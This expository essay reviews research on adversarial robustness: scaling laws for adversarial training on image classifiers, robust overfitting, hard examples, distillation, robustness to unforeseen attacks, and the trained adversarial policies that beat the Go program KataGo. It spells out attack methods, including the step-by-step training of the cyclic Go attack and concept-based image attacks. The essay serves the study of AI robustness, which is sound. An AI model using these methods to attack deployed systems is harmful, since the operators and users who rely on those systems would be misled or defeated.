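Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy, from 87.3% for the 2017 network to 93.6% for the leader and 95.76% for the transformer. Both could evidently improve on photographs, although Tsipras and colleagues had constructed a task in which a classifier can gain one only by giving up the other. Robust models still trail the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5% on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the average robust model was 12 percentage points behind it and the most robust one was 5.9 points behind.

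### ImageNet

For ImageNet, researchers usually set the limit at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. *MeanSparse* also has the highest ImageNet figure on the leaderboard, 62.12%, up from 59.56% for the network it modified.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0%, a result that isn't on the leaderboard. They used a network with a billion adjustable values and a collection of more than a billion images from the web. The largest earlier networks had about 200 million values, and most had trained on about a million images. The 11.4-percentage-point gain over the previous record is good evidence for the optimistic view.

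They reduced the computation needed by doing most of the training on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then training briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut the computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two percentage points. Without the short final stage, robust accuracy was 39.3% instead of 52.5%.

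Nobody had sorted the billion web images into categories, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its web caption. Captions provide labels with little effort, but only for things that people have already photographed and described.

### Generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the recent records depend on artificial ones. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step, generates new images of classes such as cats and ships. Each image is labelled with the class the model was set to generate, so no one has to label it by hand.

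Wu, Song and colleagues tested how much generated images help by varying the mix of real and generated images while keeping the network and the length of training the same. They measured robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| Half | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| All | 94.41% | 73.56% |

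The improvement of 17 points is surprising because the diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10, so the generated images involved no new labelling by people. They probably help because a network can memorise 50,000 images but has much more trouble memorising 50 million. The diffusion model also fills in plausible variations between the real images, which the classifier doesn't learn from the real images alone.

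Generated images add more of what the dataset already contains. A generator trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will produce more of them, but not the strange objects an AI's search might find. The rise in robust accuracy is therefore evidence only about small changes to familiar images.

### A formula for robust accuracy

To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets, a common family of convolutional networks, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training images came from seven versions of three image generators. Each network used between 5 million and 100 million of these images, nearly always once each.

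The seven versions differed in image quality, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and zero means a perfect match. The worst version had an FID of 35.54 and the best 1.65.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Image quality affects the last two terms:

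B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The other fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Poorer images raise E′, so no quantity of them can make up for their quality. A separate fit converts the loss into robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack, which is about one point higher than under AutoAttack:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The researchers used these results to choose the size of their next networks. All their fits indicated that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third as large, trained on more images with the same total computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

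Their best network had 366 million adjustable values and was trained on 500 million examples. These were drawn from 300 million different generated images and from CIFAR-10, with one real image for every seven generated ones. For a network of this size at the best available image quality, the formula gives about 73.6%, close to the 73.71% the network scored under AutoAttack. The table shows what the formula gives for larger amounts.

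| Network and data | Best current images (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| The best network's size and data | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| Ten times as much of each | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Making the network and the dataset each ten times larger takes a hundred times the computation and raises robust accuracy by about four points. Training on perfect images would raise it about as much without any extra computation. Even with unlimited data, network size and computation, robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

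Adversarial training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for ordinary training of a language model. Attacking every image accounts for a factor of nine. Most of the rest is because a convolutional network applies each weight at many places in the image.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with perfect images. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years, and it is hundreds of millions of times the computation their best network used.

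### What the forecast depends on

The plateau results partly from the formula's shape, because a formula with a constant term always levels off, and the experiments only determine which constant fits best. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more complicated formula to nearly the same experiments and got a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48. With the same conversion, that puts the plateau at about 87%.

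The formula correctly predicted the loss on two sets of generated images that the researchers had not used to fit it. But the forecast assumes that the same trend continues for networks and datasets many thousands of times larger than those in the experiments, and that FID still measures what matters as it approaches zero. It also covers only one family of networks, one dataset and one version of adversarial training.

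The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is much less certain than the plateau, because the curve is almost flat by then. According to the formula, using a thousandth of that computation would lower robust accuracy by only about 1.3 points. A small error in the fitted constants or in the estimate of human performance could therefore change the estimate of operations by a factor of a thousand or more.

Better algorithms could greatly reduce the computation needed. *MeanSparse* raised the best network's score by about 1.6 points without retraining it. According to the formula, the same gain would otherwise have taken more than four times the training computation. Wu, Song and colleagues' transformer, a type of network the formula doesn't cover, beat Bartoldson and colleagues' best WideResNet by more than a point. The transformer also improved with scale. A smaller version scored 71.31%, a larger one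 trained for the same time scored 72.17%, and training the larger one five times as long raised its score to 74.97%.

Better algorithms may not raise the maximum accuracy on attacked images much, though, because people also failed to give about a tenth of these images their original label.

So far the evidence supports Christiano's view that more data and larger networks help, and no result shows that they have stopped helping. But with these methods, matching human performance seems to take far more computation than anyone can afford. Yudkowsky's prediction that no realistic amount of computing power would remove the squiggles has also held up so far.

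### Learning the examples without handling new ones

A network that continues ordinary training on the same images usually loses little or no accuracy on new ones. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on test images rises for a while and then falls, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, credit its discovery to Rice and colleagues (2020).

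In one set of Lee and Chung's experiments, networks ended training with about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but only 42% on attacked test images. Their accuracy on attacked test images had been about seven points higher earlier in training.

This is fairly direct evidence that learning the labelled cases does not mean handling new ones. These networks had learned nearly every case, each attacked afresh throughout training and paired with its label, yet they still failed on most new images from the same source. The last part of training made them worse on new images, but developers who checked only whether a model had learned its adversarial examples would see steady improvement throughout.

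One common remedy is to set aside some images, test the network on them during training and keep the version that did best. Another is to use so many images that the network rarely trains on the same one twice. Wu, Song and colleagues relied on generated images and kept the final version of each network. Developers can't tell from either remedy how the network will do on images from a different source.

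### Hard examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace much of this overfitting to a minority of the training images. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network got each one wrong during training. Late in training, when the algorithm switched to smaller adjustments, the network began to get the 10,000 hardest images right under attack, while its accuracy on the easy images hardly changed. Its robust accuracy on test images started to fall at the same point.

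A calculation shows why attacks affect hard images most. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and an image's score is its distance from the boundary on the correct side. The classifier turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) for the correct label, and the image's influence on training is roughly one minus that probability. An easy image with a score of 5 has an influence of 0.007, and an attack that lowers the score by 1 raises this to 0.018. For a hard image with a score of 1, the same attack raises the influence from 0.27 to 0.5. Hard images therefore account for much of what drives the network's training.

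Lee and colleagues tested whether that effort was useful by leaving images out:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the data made the network more robust but lowered its accuracy on clean images. Removing still more hard images eventually lowered robust accuracy too, and the best amount to remove depended on the perturbation limit.

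In another test, they measured accuracy on only the 5,000 hardest images. A network that had trained on them got up to 100% of them right under attack, while a network that had trained only on the other 45,000 got none right. The selection partly explains this result, since an image counts as hard because networks keep getting it wrong. But networks can learn from hard images. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest gave 77.60% clean accuracy, almost the same as training on the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the same hard images gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, worse than guessing, compared with 39.56% for the easy ones.

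In the most informative experiment on the proposal to label strange cases, Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, and robust accuracy on test images hardly changed. The correct labels on these images had therefore contributed almost nothing to robustness. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images did reduce robust accuracy.

Hard CIFAR-10 images are the closest thing in these experiments to the unusual examples that developers would collect on purpose, though they aren't edge cases in the full sense because they come from the same dataset as the other images. If the examples developers collect behave the same way, a model could learn every one of them without getting better at handling new ones.

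Leaving out hard images is unattractive when they are the cases that matter most. Lee and colleagues found that softening the labels on these images raised robust accuracy about as much as removing them did, and clean accuracy fell only slightly. A softer label trains the network towards, say, 90% confidence instead of certainty, which makes it less likely to memorise the image. They propose softening the labels more for harder images.

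### Why robust teachers fail

Very large networks take a lot of computing power to run, so developers often train a smaller "student" network to copy a large "teacher". In adversarial distillation, they train the student on attacked images to match the probabilities that a robust teacher assigns to each class. Lee and Chung compared many publicly available teachers and found that, contrary to what one would expect, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

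Their explanation also involves images that networks can't learn robustly. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks, using six training methods with ten random starting points each. They then took each network at its best point in training and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. There were 8,979 for the smallest design and 1,559 for the largest.

This fits Christiano's view that robust classification needs larger networks. But a larger network can also memorise more, and a count based on training images can't fully separate the two explanations. The number of images that all 60 networks got right did not increase with size, and was 19,385 for the smallest design and 16,397 for the largest.

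A large teacher may be confident about an image because it relies on a feature that the student is too small to represent. The student can match this confidence only by memorising accidental details of the image. Lee and Chung proved that this can happen in a simplified model where the student can respond to only one of two useful features. A few training examples that contain only the other feature are enough. The student fits them by memorising their noise, which an attacker can then exploit to fool it on new examples, including those with the feature it can respond to. The error rate under attack is at least about one half, but it approaches zero if the teacher is uncertain about those few training examples.

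Experiments with real images gave a similar result. Lee and Chung used five distillation methods to train student models from each of two robust teacher models, one that made confident predictions on the unlearnable images and one that made uncertain predictions on them.

| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
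| Fall from the peak during training (20-step PGD) | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The confident teacher's students are the networks that reached 96% on their training images. The theorem assumes that the student cannot detect one feature, so it can't show how often this happens in practice, but the experiments suggest it is often enough to matter.

This also applies to labels from people, because an ordinary label assigns full confidence to one class. Ordinary adversarial training behaved like training with the confident teacher in both the theory and the experiments, so even a correct label can make a network less robust if the network can't represent the reason for it. For developers who label strange cases, the number and accuracy of the labels may matter less than whether the network is large enough to learn from them.

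### Choosing which examples to attack

Developers can also save computation by attacking only the images that are likely to be informative. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attacked a quarter of the images in each batch and trained on the rest unaltered. Their most successful version was more likely to attack an image when the network's scores for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class were closer together.

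| Images attacked in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter, mostly close calls | 79.32% | 40.25% |

The choice of images clearly mattered, since a random quarter did much worse. But the baseline, attacking every image, was weak. It gave only 38.02%, less than Mądry and colleagues achieved in 2017, so the method might not help a well-trained network. Training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199, although Ye and colleagues describe it as nearly halved.

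Ye and colleagues' result need not conflict with the finding that hard images reduce robustness, because the two involve different kinds of hard image. Their method favoured images near the boundary, on either side, where the network's two leading scores were close. Images that the network confidently gets wrong are far from the boundary, so the method seldom attacks them. These are the images a network is most likely to have to memorise.

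## Whether protection extends to kinds of example not trained on

One critic of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that adversarial training merely patches symptoms. If so, a network trained on one kind of attack should fail against other kinds. Robust accuracy within a single threat model can't test this, because the attacker makes the same kind of change in training and testing.

### Other changes to an image

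The usual threat model limits the change to each pixel value separately. Another limits the sum of the changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot. A third lets the attacker rotate and shift the picture. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared all three on CIFAR-10. They allowed changes of up to 4/255 per value, a sum of up to 2,000/255 (enough to switch seven of the picture's 3,072 values from darkest to brightest), or rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to three pixels.

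A network trained only on per-value changes had 71.0% accuracy when the attacker used those changes. The table shows the accuracy when the attacker could choose, for each image, between a per-value change and a second kind of change.

| Training | Second kind: summed change | Second kind: rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Per-value changes only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Second kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
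| Both kinds | 61.1% | 65.7% |

Training on summed changes also gave a lot of protection against per-value changes, but training on per-value changes did not give much against summed changes. Training on rotations gave none. A single network trained on both summed and per-value changes did much better, scoring 61.1%. Separate networks scored 71.0% against per-value changes and 66.2% against summed changes, so a single network that matched both could have scored 66.2%. The networks trained on both kinds fitted their training data perfectly, so they failed only on new images.

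An attacker can also combine the two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh trained one network on both kinds, but never on the two together. When they combined a smaller rotation with a smaller per-value change, that network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

Part of the difficulty may be that a network needs different features to resist different attacks. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can reverse the sign of the average of the 10,000 weak values but hardly affects the one strong value. An attacker whose changes can total at most 2 can reverse the sign of the strong value but move the weak average by only 0.0002.

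Suppose an input's strong value points to class 1 and its weak average points to class −1. The first attacker may have reversed the weak values of a class 1 input, or the second may equally have reversed the strong value of a class −1 input. The two attacks produce the same distribution of inputs, so any answer the classifier gives will be wrong for one of them. Its error rates against the two attackers therefore add up to at least 100%, and on average it can do no better than guessing. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for every possible classifier, so neither more data nor a larger network would help.

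They don't claim that photographs are like this, and the 61.1% in the table shows that CIFAR-10 is not.

### Attacks missing from training

Developers can train a network only on attacks they already know about. To simulate new ones, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces attacks that look nothing like the usual ones. One covers the picture with snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction to mislead the network. Others add fog, warp the image, or alter the compressed form in which JPEG stores it. Random snow or fog has little effect on a classifier, and even heavy random snow does less harm than light snow that an attack has optimised.

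They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack, so a score of 100 means the two are equal. The table gives results for networks trained on images in which each pixel value could change by up to a set limit, measured on the 0–255 brightness scale.

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | Score on per-value changes | Average score on six other attacks |
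|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training also protected against other attacks, which counts against the strongest version of the claim about symptoms. A network trained at a limit of 4 had an average score three times that of an ordinary network on attacks it had not been trained on. At higher limits, protection against the trained attack kept improving, but protection against the others fell. Developers who tested only against per-value changes would have chosen a network trained at 16 over one trained at 4, and ended up with less protection against the other attacks.

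Training on changes limited by their overall size worked better, with an average score of 50.7 on the six other attacks. Training on both kinds at once took twice the computation and raised the score to 50.9. So adding a second kind of attack to training helped against that kind, as in Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, but gave almost no extra protection against kinds left out of training.

In an expanded version of the same work, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) used eight attacks on the full ImageNet dataset, including one that overlays coloured polygons and one that adds rings like those in wood. They checked with human viewers that the pictures were still recognisable. The figures below are plain accuracies. ResNet-50 is a standard convolutional network, and the other two are newer designs.

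| Network | Adversarial training | Per-value attack (4/255) | Average over eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Per-value changes | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Changes of limited overall size | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| Large ConvNeXt V2 | None | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| Vision transformer | Per-value changes | 57.1% | 25.8% |

The large ConvNeXt V2 has no resistance to the usual attack, yet it does better on the unseen attacks than either adversarially trained ResNet-50. This isn't a fair test of adversarial training, because ConvNeXt V2 is a stronger network trained on many more photographs, but it does show that general improvements in vision can protect against unfamiliar attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that progress on ordinary image benchmarks had at least partly tracked this protection. The best network they tested, a large vision transformer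 called DINOv2, had no adversarial training and averaged only about 27%.

The averages also combine very different results. Adversarial training on per-value changes raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 6.3% to 23.9% against the wood rings, but only from 0.0% to 0.7% against the polygons.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports a method meant to improve training on several kinds of example at once, and compares it with Tramèr and Boneh's. Methods of this type protect against changes that developers have listed, so they don't solve the problem of attacks missing from the list.

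### Unaltered photographs and new scenes

Some unaltered photographs fool classifiers. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 such photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers started with photographs that people had uploaded and tagged, then discarded those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly or misclassified with low confidence. They then removed by hand any pictures with more than one object.

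ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a particular ResNet-50 misclassified, so that network's score doesn't show how common such pictures are. But networks with other designs, which weren't used to choose the pictures, also do badly on them. These failures are outside the threat model of ordinary adversarial training, because a photograph of a dragonfly on an unusual background isn't a slightly altered version of any training image. The labels come from the people who took or uploaded the pictures, so ImageNet-A is closer than PGD to the proposal to collect strange cases and label them.

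An attacker can now generate such pictures instead of searching for them. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) start with a concept, such as one particular dog, instead of a single image. They represent the concept as a probability distribution over pictures of that dog, and draw pictures from it that also mislead the classifier. These pictures can differ in pose, viewpoint or background. They report that this attack is more efficient than altering one image and produces more varied examples.

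This attack can change every pixel by a large amount, so the label is right only if the generated picture still shows a recognisable dog. Training on these pictures would cover far more of the space of images than training on PGD examples, but someone would have to check at least some of the labels.

### How a weak program beat KataGo

The board game Go provides a test of how well adversarial training works when nobody has to judge strange cases, because the rules determine who has won and so supply the correct labels. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

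KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than the best human players. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses these estimates to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs specifically to beat it. The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any player, but the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked. Training went as follows:

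1. Give the attacking program a network with random starting values.
2. Have it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and train it only on its own moves.
3. When it looks ahead, use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever the attacking program wins often enough, switch to a stronger version or give KataGo more search.

The first attack won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attack led KataGo to pass while it was behind on points. Training the attack took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

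A new attacking program, trained against the corrected KataGo, found a different weakness. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it doesn't. Its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often corrects the estimate only one move before the capture.

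This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any person. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which would take KataGo more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attack took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacking program loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only because of KataGo's mistake, which people can also learn to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong player, studied the games and then beat a top KataGo bot without computer help. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, lists 14 wins in 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

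### Training on attack positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 with a form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions that already contained a cyclic group. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players sent in other examples.

A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about the attack, reports that the network's predictions changed dramatically within two months. They estimate that these positions had previously appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of games, too rarely for the network to learn a general method.

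By May 2023, the original attack won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack further against the new networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using a ring of stones but in a slightly different form.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested new attacks on KataGo. The table shows how each attack performed against the version of KataGo it was made for. The last column compares the total computation used to produce the attack, including earlier attacks it built on, with the total used to produce that version of KataGo.

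| KataGo version | Attack | Visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |

(The first share is below the 14% of Wang and colleagues because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation.)

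The "gift" attack exploits a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. A person would not offer the stones. KataGo does so even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. Wu later found that older versions of KataGo misjudge these positions too, so adversarial training probably didn't create the weakness.

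In February 2024, Wu added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's from 91% to zero. A newly trained cyclic attack then won 75% of games against the May network, and 56% when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

The percentages in the last column overstate the computation this new attack required, because most of it had gone into earlier attacks. Starting from the attack of May 2023, the researchers needed 293 days of computation on a single AI chip. KataGo's training had taken the equivalent of about 41,500 such days, so an attacker who could reuse the old attack needed only about 0.7% as much computation to adapt it.

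### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Attack positions made up only a small share of KataGo's official training, and people chose many of them by hand. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo more thoroughly against attacks, starting from the undefended 2022 network. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacking program until KataGo's win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacking program against the improved KataGo. When KataGo was being trained, 18% of its games were against the attacking program and the rest were ordinary games against itself.

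After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo won nearly every game against the attacks it had trained on, at least when it could search a little. The final attack, made after the last defence, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

This attack had developed alongside the defence, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers therefore also trained a separate attack, starting from an early version of the original one that had not yet learned to make rings. It still learned a cyclic attack, using less than 5% of the computation used for the defended network, and won 81% of games at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. The original attack on the undefended KataGo had quickly learned to win at such levels of search. So nine rounds of training had made KataGo harder to attack, but it was still vulnerable.

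The defended network was also weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network that the researchers started from won 66% of games against it. In principle, a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so this loss of strength comes from the training method, not the game.

Making attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. In image recognition, PGD can find a new adversarial example in a fraction of a second, but each round in Go required training a new player. The nine rounds produced only nine attacks, all cyclic.

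### Replacing the network

KataGo used a convolutional network. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. If so, a transformer might do better.

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go from scratch, without using games from the older networks. At 32,768 visits, it played about as well as the best human players. The original cyclic attack, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the attack won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

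In total, this attack used 4.7 times as much computation as training the transformer did, although the additional training alone used less. The result is therefore poor evidence about how much computation someone would need to attack a fully trained transformer. But it does show that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent who builds these positions. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network that mixes the two designs, which was more robust than a purely convolutional one on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

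KataGo has since moved to transformers. *AI Sensei's Transformers are here*, an announcement by a Go analysis service, reports that the new network gives much stronger analysis and misreads fewer complicated fights, but these claims concern ordinary strength. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't measure the robustness of KataGo in 2026. The old attacks probably do badly against the current version, since KataGo has learned to resist every attack whose positions Wu added, but its history gives less reason to expect it to resist a newly trained attack.

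### Failures that remain when labels are free

None of these failures came from a shortage of correct labels for finished games. A mid-game position is labelled with the result of playing on from there, so the label can be wrong if both sides misunderstand the position. But this can't have been the main obstacle, because KataGo quickly learned the right answer for the cyclic positions it was given. It then failed on new cases of the same general kind.

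A person needs far fewer examples than KataGo. Someone who understands one cyclic attack knows to capture the stones inside the ring, whatever the ring's size or position. Tseng and colleagues report that amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time. For KataGo, variations that hardly matter to a person seem to be separate problems.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an article about this research, KataGo's developer explains that cyclic fights come in an enormous number of kinds, because many features of the position can vary independently. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 kinds. A network would need a very long list of examples to learn them one at a time, but only a few to learn the general rule. An attacking program is a poor source of varied training examples, because it can stop at the first kind that works.

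Some evidence suggests that adversarial training changed more than KataGo's answers to particular positions. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The clearest differences were in a few parts of one layer, and adversarial training had changed the activity of the same parts in a similar way. So the training seems to have affected the mechanism behind the mistake, but not enough to prevent the mistake for every kind of ring.

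All this fits Yudkowsky's expectation that a determined search will keep finding failures, but it doesn't show that the failures are permanent. Each successful defence against a known attack took few resources, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computation against an adversarially trained KataGo than against an undefended one, and consider it plausible that with much more of this training, attacks would take too much computation to be practical. Nine rounds is few compared with the millions of attacked images in ordinary adversarial training.

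It is also unclear whether Go is an easier or a harder case than other tasks. Tseng and colleagues chose it as an easy one because KataGo is far better than people at ordinary play, an attacker can make only legal moves, and Go has always been a contest between opponents. They argue that if adversarial training fails in Go, making a system robust in the open-ended real world will probably be even harder. But KataGo learned almost everything from games against itself, whereas a language model learns from the writing of millions of people, who have described many more strange situations than self-play produces. The weakness may therefore come more from KataGo's narrow experience than from neural networks in general.

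The attacker also has unusual advantages. It makes half of the moves, so it can steer the game towards the one kind of position that KataGo misjudges, and it can practise against a copy of KataGo that never changes. An AI that searches for good plans has no opponent steering it towards its errors, although its own search may lead it to them.

KataGo can check a move by searching through what follows, because the rules of Go specify exactly what each move does. More search reduced its losses from 97% of games at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million. An AI planning in the real world has no exact rules for predicting consequences, so extra search may be less useful for catching mistakes.

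KataGo also has to choose a move or pass on every turn, even in a position unlike any it has seen. A system that can refuse strange cases or ask a person about them might avoid some such failures, if it can tell which cases are strange. KataGo was 99% confident of winning shortly before it lost a ring of stones, which suggests that its confidence would have been a poor warning.

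## How well people label adversarial examples

In Go, the rules determine the correct labels. In image recognition, an altered picture inherits the original picture's label, and usually nobody checks whether it is still correct. When researchers have shown altered pictures to people, most of the inherited labels were right, but the wrong ones matter more as networks become more robust.

### Altered images that no longer fit their labels

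An invalid adversarial example is an altered image whose original label no longer fits what people see in it. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such images among the failures of their best CIFAR-10 network. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Three members of the team labelled all 2,629 altered images, choosing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes and rating their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the unaltered originals. GPT-4 also labelled the altered images.

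On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the altered images, and GPT-4 gave it to 44%. Nobody judged the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly. The researchers assumed that people would get all of these right, which puts human accuracy at 90.46% across all 10,000 images. The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label comes from this figure.

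However, a person can misread a valid image or correctly guess the label of an invalid one, so Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the invalid images directly. They treated an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. For 39% of these, most judges chose the same wrong label as the network, because the attack had made the image look like a different class. The rest were too unclear to recognise.

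Some of the human errors had nothing to do with the attack. The judges' accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. Mistakes they would have made anyway could account for about a third of their errors on the altered images. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and some are hard to recognise even when unaltered.

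The study also had only three participants, all of whom worked on the project. They judged attacks aimed at a network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would resist attacks aimed at them.

Even so, if the count is right, 28% of the network's apparent failures (727 of 2,629) were images with the wrong label. Leaving these out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so these images explain why neither people nor the network scores 100%, but not why the network does worse.

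*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. An attack on a network that combines several resolutions, within the same limit of 8/255, changed a picture of a house so that both the network and most people called it a road. People also consistently took an altered picture of the sea for a mountain.

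The size of a change is a poor guide to whether the old label still applies, because a much more conspicuous change can leave it intact. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test in which six people sorted photographs overlaid with geometric masks into ten classes, with no time limit. They averaged more than 93% at every level of difficulty, although each level had only 25 photographs.

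### Networks that ignore too much

A network can also fail by giving the same answer when the correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A network that is too insensitive to such changes still calls it a 3. Adversarial training can teach this mistake because it keeps the original label, "3", even when the perturbation limit allows the image to become a 5.

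They altered handwritten digits from MNIST to find out how often this happens. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and made the test digit as much like it as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

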